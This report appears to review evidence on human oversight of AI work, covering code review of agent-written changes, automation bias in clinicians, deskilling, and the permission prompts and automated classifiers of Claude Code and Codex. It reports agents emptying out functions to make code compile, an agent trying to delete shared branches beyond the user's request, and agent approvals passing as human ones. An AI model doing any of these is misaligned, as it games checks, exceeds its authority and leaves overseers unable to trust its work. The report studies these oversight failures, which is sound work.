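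A developer who reviews code that her AI agent wrote is only partly independent of it. She did not write the lines, so she may notice a slip that she would have missed in her own code. But she did write the task. Suppose she tells the agent to apply a customer's discount before tax when the contract says after. The agent does so and adds tests that confirm the result. When she reviews the code, she finds that it does what she wanted, while a colleague who knew the contract would have caught the error. She also wants the job finished, which is the conflict of interest that Mitchell and colleagues describe in developers who supervise their own agents.

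Independent reviewers want someone they can question. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that they were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if a person could explain why the project needed it, had tested it beyond the automatic checks, answered questions and would maintain the code after it was merged. They did not reject code simply because AI had written it.

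### What an approval proves

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how little an approval on GitHub can establish. It describes a case at Bashi AI, a London company that makes software for analysing loans. The company was preparing for a security audit, so it wanted evidence that a second person had approved every change. Manji leads its three-person engineering team, and his coding agents worked through his own GitHub account.

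All 263 merges into the main code in the two weeks from 3 October 2026 followed the company's rule. Each had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's, both for the exact version merged. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account, which GitHub recorded as one colleague approving another's work. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it.

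An auditor could tell from GitHub which account approved a change, which version it approved, when, and whether the tests had already passed, but not whether a person had read the code or decided to accept it. Manji can't tell either, because he made some decisions himself and had an agent pass them on, left others to agents he had told to look for faults, and didn't record which were which. Some of the 71 approvals may therefore reflect his own decisions.

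The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, but one engineer told Manji that AI reviewers read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the findings and decided. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure first. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

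This evidence comes from one small startup over a short period, and the engineers were answering questions from their boss. But the weakness would exist wherever agents act through people's accounts. Manji suggests giving agents their own accounts and requiring approval from a named person whose account no agent can use, though he had not yet tried this. He also points out that since September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires. A project that allows this and requires only one approval could satisfy its rule without involving a second person.

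### A million new lines in eleven days

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had recurred in Bun. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days. The pull request for the translation added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, which is roughly a year of full-time work.

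Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains what he relied on instead:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Claude wrote the rules down, and he read them over.
2. He tried the method on three files before letting it loose on all 1,448.
3. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, at least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but none of the first agent's reasoning.
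4. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents then fixed under the same kind of review.
5. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks, had to pass on every platform. Because they were written in a third language, they could run unchanged on the new version. Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped.
6. He compared much of the old and new code side by side himself, and watched whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

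When something went wrong, he changed the instructions rather than the code. He once told the agents to get everything to compile, and they did so partly by emptying out functions that failed to compile. He added a rule for the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Several involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust removes from the finished product, so the code worked in development but failed for users. A person comparing the two versions side by side could easily have missed it too. Since the merge, AI tools have carried out eleven security reviews, and a program constantly feeds Bun's parsers unusual inputs to try to make them fail. People review the resulting fixes.

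Sumner is not neutral, because Anthropic owns Bun and he used Anthropic's model before its release. But Anthropic has shipped the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy.

Few projects could copy the method safely. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that it requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. At public prices, the rewrite would have cost about $165,000. Bun also had an old program that showed how the new one should behave, which new software lacks.

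### The disputed rule at Amazon

In March 2026, press reports said that Amazon had begun requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes before release. Amazon denied having such a rule, so the reports are weak evidence that a large company has returned to compulsory human review.

Such a rule would supply the experienced, independent reader who is missing when a developer alone checks an agent's work. But it would be hard to enforce, because a company would need to know which changes involved AI. Engineers at Bashi AI labelled such changes inconsistently. Duma and colleagues had to remove 1,044 supposedly human pull requests from their data because bots or AI agents had made them.

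Open-source projects have published clearer rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, which found that 118 had a policy on AI. About three quarters of those policies required a person to be involved, though this can mean only that the contributor must understand the code, not that a second person must read it.

### Whether to keep reading every line

Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions to find out what developers argue. Those who would give up line-by-line reading point out that agents multiply the amount of code while the number of reviewers stays the same. They argue that a reviewer with too much to read will skim, and that an approval based on skimming can be worse than none if it leads others to think someone has checked the code. They would rather have people examine the design and the riskiest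 changes, and leave the rest to tests and AI reviewers.

Some companies already work this way. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes how the company first automatically approved pull requests that only changed tests, then built a system in which two AI reviewers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, separately examine other low-risk changes. Using two companies' models is a sensible precaution, since a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may well overlook the same things.

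The evidence for AI reviewers working alone is weaker than their makers suggest. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that developers merged 45.2% of the pull requests on which only AI reviewers had commented, compared with 68.4% of those with only human comments. In most of the abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantial problem. But the merge rates may differ because people did not bother to comment on changes that were never going to succeed, and the tools have improved since the data were collected.

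Developers who want to keep reading the code worry about faulty code that looks right. Agents write tidy, conventional code, and a reader may assume it works because it looks polished. Tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. An engineer at Bashi AI ran a test that had passed on the company's server, and it failed three times out of five.

Either side can use that example, because the engineer found the fault by running the code rather than by reading it. Both engineers told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values, and had added little when they only read the diff. This suggests that teams lose more by giving up independent tests than by giving up reading the code. Bun could do without a full reading because it had an unusually good independent test. A new feature often has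 no such test, so a person who knows what the software is for may be the only check on whether it does the right thing.

Reading code also gives somebody an understanding of it, which no test can replace. Developers in Agarwal and colleagues' sample call the loss of this understanding "comprehension debt", meaning that the program works but nobody knows it well enough to repair it later. The loss can compound, because people who neither write code nor read it closely become worse at reviewing it. Sumner could judge the translation of Bun partly because he had spent a year writing Bun's first version by hand.

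## How well people catch a machine's errors

A reviewer can change a machine's accuracy in two ways. She can correct some of its errors, and she can spoil some outputs that were right, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman whom the software had correctly scored as low-risk. Suppose the machine errs at rate *e*, the reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors, and she spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is then:

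*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds.

A reviewer who corrects half of a machine's errors (*d* = 50%) and spoils 2% of its correct outputs (*f* = 2%) can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the machine is wrong. If it gets 100 outputs in 1,000 wrong, she corrects 50 of them and spoils 18 of the other 900, which leaves 68 wrong and cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.8%. If a better machine gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, she corrects five and spoils about 20, which raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.5%. Her review reduces errors only when the machine's own error rate, *e*, is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), which for her is about 3.8%.

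To improve on the better machine's results, she would have to overrule it less often. Catching more errors would not be enough, because even if she caught all ten, the 20 outputs she spoiled would leave the error rate at about 2%, twice the machine's own. If she still caught half the errors, review would reduce errors overall once she spoiled fewer than about one correct output in 200.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally harmful. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. With the 1% machine, review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are more than about four times as harmful as those she adds.

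Its weakest assumption is that *d* and *f* stay fixed when the machine changes. Someone who meets ten errors in 1,000 outputs probably watches less closely than someone who meets 100, and the errors that remain in a better machine may be harder to see. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will probably raise both *d* and *f*. How many errors a reviewer catches also depends heavily on whether she makes the same mistakes as the machine, since she can't correct an error she would have made herself. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a theoretical paper on decisions with two possible answers, therefore includes the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's.

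### Wrong advice, given on purpose

Researchers measure how often people catch errors by planting them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience. The last column of the table applies the formula to these results.

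| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate error rate over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been wrong on 30% of the images. The most experienced radiologists did about as well, and the others did worse.

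These figures don't apply directly to a hospital. As Sánchez points out, the made-up product was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The high error rate gave the radiologists many chances to be misled, but also more reason to become wary than a product that failed once a month would have.

Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked 20 scans for weak bulges in the brain's arteries, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings with the AI, compared with 63.3% without it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without the AI. But each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings.

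A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the AI. This is stronger evidence of harm than a comparison between good and bad advice, because the readers did worse than they had without help. It also fits an older concern that readers come to see areas left unmarked by mammography software as safe. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so the study can't show how often this happens in ordinary screening.

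*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other group.

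Those averages cover all six cases. The adjusted gap in reasoning scores was 14 points, so if it came entirely from the three sabotaged cases, the bad advice lowered scores on each by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

People may have similar trouble catching errors in advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

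Doctors may also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had asked poor questions or held on to their first idea, but they did not test either explanation.

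Sánchez proposes that how well people catch errors depends on how hard the advice is to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one independently. The hypothesis is plausible, but no trial has tested it directly, and the mammogram experiment suggests that advice on images can also mislead badly when it is a verdict rather than a mark.

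### When people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations of individual results and corrected for small samples.

On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

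In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

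If that is right, a person's corrections are least likely to help in tasks where the machine outperforms a company's staff, and those are the tasks for which companies tend to install machines. Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators in 1983.

The AI in those experiments was mostly older software for classification or prediction. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons had tested the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the agents'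 errors may have gone unnoticed.

These averages do not show that removing the person would be safe. They measure performance on the cases that experimenters chose, usually ordinary ones, and provide little evidence about the rare failures that an overseer is there to stop. Many practical trials, including MASAI, can't show whether removing the person would be safe either, because they had no group in which the software worked alone.

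Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical participant attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without hearing whether any answer was right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with such feedback. When people saw both feedback and the AI's explanations, the person and AI together tended to do better than whichever of them was better alone (*g* = 0.3, though the uncertainty range includes zero). When people saw explanations without feedback, the pair did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31).

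None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference. The criticism of the laboratory is fair, but much real oversight also happens without prompt feedback, as with radiologists who overlook a cancer and the university tutors who reviewed the AI learning assistant.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

Deskilling shows up only when the machine is switched off, and the best evidence on it comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can become cancerous. Software can highlight possible polyps on the screen. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

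Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors at four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI after its use had become routine. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors who performed them found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

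AI may well make doctors worse, but the before-and-after comparison that many people have since quoted as proof cannot establish it. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall, such as the season, the workload or the kind of patient who still had an examination without AI. The study had no group of similar doctors who never got the software, which would have shown whether detection was dropping anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and the fall remained, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* notes that the known differences would normally have favoured higher detection in the later period, which makes an unlucky mix of patients a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

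Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may have developed a bad habit rather than lost skill. A doctor used to seeing a highlighted box may search less carefully without one, and might recover as soon as somebody pointed this out. The three months of records don't show which happened.

A later study in Norway found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, differences that chance could explain. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but almost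 none of the improvement over the first period remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The Norwegian study is the stronger of the two because its researchers planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. But it also lacked a group that never used AI, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In the 685-patient trial, much of the software's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. The Norwegian count would leave out most of these, so doctors could have become worse at finding the smallest growths without the results showing it. Deskilling in colonoscopy is a reasonable worry, but nobody has confirmed it yet.

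### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim about AI agents, that "oversight degrades the overseer." They add approval fatigue to Bainbridge's point about skill, arguing that supervising an agent wears out a person's attention and also takes away the practice needed to recognise mistakes. People then fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, trust that an agent will do what its plan says, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

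Developers often train AI systems on feedback from people, including whether users approved the output. A tired overseer is likely to approve anything that reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as success, the next version will tend to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries and plans, which make careless approval even easier. An agent might also learn which kinds of failure its overseers rarely inspect.

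The paper argues a position without a new experiment, so its claims need to be checked against other people's evidence. The claim about attention holds up fairly well, since it fits the habit of approving that Yu and colleagues suspected in regular reviewers of agents' code. Faas and colleagues found that the eight tutors disliked how repetitive their reviewing was, but found the work mostly tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way. The researchers did not measure whether the tutors became worse at spotting the assistant's mistakes.

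The evidence for loss of skill is weaker. The colonoscopy studies conflict, and they concern doctors working with a tool, which is not quite the same as supervising an agent. The paper also cites an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't show that people who check essays get worse at checking. A reviewer who reads code carefully and runs it is still practising some skills, even if she writes none. The loss probably depends on how much of the work is left to her, and the paper doesn't specify how much is enough.

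The training loop is the most speculative part. Each step is plausible, and research has shown that users prefer models that flatter them. But Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop, and they do not present a case in which overseers' fatigue affected training and made a system harder to oversee.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, they reply, whereas an agent takes a series of actions while the person tries to keep up. That difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people would fail to adapt. If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, people may learn to supervise agents quite well once somebody tells them which of their approvals were mistakes.

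An overseer can also fall behind because the model improves, even if her own skill stays the same. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The best model scored 39% in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026. An expert who relies on her own judgment to correct that model will now be wrong more often than it is, and practice without AI won't close a gap that large.

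### Remedies that researchers have tested

The oldest remedy is to have people reach their own judgment before they see the machine's, as the mammography software of 1998 was meant to do. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, giving 70 US physicians the same written cases as Goh and colleagues. One group saw the AI's diagnosis first, while the other wrote down an answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise their own. In both groups, the system could also compare the physician's opinion with the AI's and criticize each.

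Physicians working without AI scored 75%. Those who answered first and then consulted the AI scored 82%, and those who saw its answer first scored 85%. The difference between the two AI groups could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The AI alone averaged 87%.

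Among physicians who followed the instructions, answering first added about a minute and a half per case, on top of ten and a half minutes. It also influenced the AI's answers, because these physicians pasted their own diagnoses into the system along with the case. In 48% of a sample of their cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Telling the model to disregard the physician's opinion did not reliably prevent this. A designer could avoid the problem by having the AI answer before it receives the physician's view, then hiding the result until the physician has committed to an answer.

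The trial has a larger limitation as a test of oversight, because nobody planted errors in the AI's advice. It shows that answering before consulting the AI doesn't greatly improve decisions when the advice is mostly good, but it didn't test whether doing so protects people from bad advice, which is the reason for the practice. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI, but fell in 12, which hints at the risk.

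In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious, deliberately planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how far to trust each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

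The result is encouraging, but other machines may have done much of the checking. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families, so the physicians effectively had a second machine opinion on where to look. The remedy therefore requires three extra model runs per case and will fail when all the models make the same mistake. A green light on a wrong answer might then leave a physician more confident than no light would. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped.

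The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people catch a model's errors. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians reading radiology cases were better at correcting a model's mistakes when it explained its reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not make its biased answers less misleading, though the estimates were extremely imprecise. Perhaps an explanation helps people who know enough to find the flaw in it and persuades everyone else. Few doctors see many rare blood diseases, so the physicians in the second study may have lacked that knowledge.

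Training people about AI is cheap and popular, but the evidence that it helps them catch errors is weak. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and the planted errors still misled them. Every participant had taken the course, so the study does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Giving the person and the machine separate parts of a job may help more than asking one to check the other. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the person and the machine. But this compares different experiments, and tasks that are easy to divide may also be better suited to teamwork. When the work is divided, nobody reviews the machine's share unless someone is assigned to.

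Mitchell and colleagues propose adding friction at important moments, for instance by asking the overseer, before she approves, what evidence would change her mind. They acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. An employer who adds such questions to every routine step may also cause the approval fatigue that the questions were meant to prevent.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, and treating a miss as a sign that the overseer needs a break or retraining. Researchers have used planted errors to measure automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of whether regular planting keeps overseers alert. Someone would have to create realistic errors and remove every one before it reached a patient or customer, and employers could use the records to monitor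 employees. Overseers who expect planted errors may catch more real ones, but they may also reject more correct outputs. If the machine is very accurate, the additional wrong rejections can easily outweigh the additional errors caught.

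## Approval in software engineering: from asking a person each time to an automated check

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands before anyone reviews its pull request, and a command that wipes a database does its damage immediately. Makers of coding agents therefore added permission prompts. The best-documented example is Claude Code. Anthropic has published figures on how people answer its prompts, and in 2026 it began using a second AI model to answer most of them.

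### A question before every command

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer, such as one to run a program or delete a folder). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". The user saw the command and could allow it, refuse it, or allow it and choose not to be asked again. Willison quotes a member of the Claude Code team who remembers reading each permission prompt "extremely carefully" in the early days and often saying no.

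*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs of many products and finds that the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, also gives the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code that file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files.

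Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic interprets these rates as a sign of approval fatigue. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it examines.

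Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

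### How users reduced the stops

Some users gave standing permissions. A rule that allows one test command is narrow, but a rule that allows any Python code permits almost everything, since a script can delete files or send them elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python that permitted nearly as much.

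*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among OpenAI's staff. A sizable minority let Codex, the company's coding agent, run every command that began with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself in a mode that skips approvals.

Other users ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. An action that can't escape the sandbox needs less scrutiny, but someone has to configure each new capability, and much ordinary work needs the network. By default, OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It needs permission only for anything beyond that. Codex once had a stricter setting that asked about every command that changed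 anything, even inside the sandbox, but according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI retired it in August 2026.

Finally, users could switch the prompts off. Claude Code's option for this is called "dangerously skip permissions", and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and the code editor Cursor have similar modes. The official default still required a person to approve every command, but by summer 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts off.

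### Whether users moved from approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that these users were still overseeing the agent, but in another way. People with fewer than 50 past sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work from the agent's start to its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, ready to intervene.

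Part of this must be right, since a user who gets no approval prompts can only stop something by interrupting. It is harder to tell whether she is watching more closely.

The rate counts interruptions per turn, and turns differ in length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one instruction led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed expert. Being good at a task is different from having used Claude Code for months, but if experienced users' turns are longer in the same proportion, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. The extra interruptions per turn would then come entirely from longer turns.

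Users most often interrupted the agent to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to carry on alone (7%). These users were paying attention, but mostly to steer the work. They may not have been looking for dangerous commands, and the study did not measure whether they would have noticed one in time.

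Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the original settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. The people with 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The study covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so they must have averaged roughly five sessions a day.

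Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correcting, so a rise or fall in interventions doesn't by itself establish how carefully people are overseeing it.

Independent evidence partly supports the watching theory. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents as they worked, and 52.3% said they let the agent run and checked the result, so some did both. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning.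 Nobody watched that agent overnight, so the oversight consisted of reviewing its finished work.

### How the automated approver works

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. It began as a trial for teams, and Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced it for the cheaper Pro plan. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and it later became the default on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

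Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's documentation, sets out the order in which Claude Code handles each action. With some exceptions, it goes like this:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Claude Code then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Developers can see and undo such edits with version control.
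3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and anything that uses the network.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. A quick first pass is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier evaluates the action again with explicit reasoning.

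By default the classifier blocks actions such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, sending sensitive data outside the company, changing a live system, or merging a pull request that no person has approved. It also has to judge what the user authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete copies of the code on the shared server. Auto mode should block this deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

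A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For instance, to let the agent overwrite shared history, the user must name the branch as well as say "you can force-push". Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and a limit is lost if the message stating it is removed, so a written rule is safer.

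When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The user is notified and can approve the blocked action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and automatic approval resumes once the user approves an action. In an unattended run there is usually nobody to ask, so the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the job.

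Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of pausing to ask what the user meant, which may remove some useful exchanges with the user. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, a similar system for Codex. In an illustrative sample from the company, Codex performed 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside the sandbox, where they needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the manual system. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

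The two companies give their approving models different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its earlier actions. Claude Code's classifier normally gets neither. The extra context may help with ambiguous cases, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's account of its actions. A Codex user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the user isn't entitled to overrule that kind of refusal.

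In both products, people do much of the oversight before the agent starts, by writing rules and choosing which systems it may access. Baum and Laux would call this advance correction. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published recipes for running agents in repeated cycles without step-by-step instructions. Half relied mainly on fixed checks, such as whether a test passes, and only one relied mainly on a person. People who publish such recipes want agents to run unattended, so this sample probably exaggerates how far ordinary practice has moved toward automated checks.

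### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed about nine, or 17%. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

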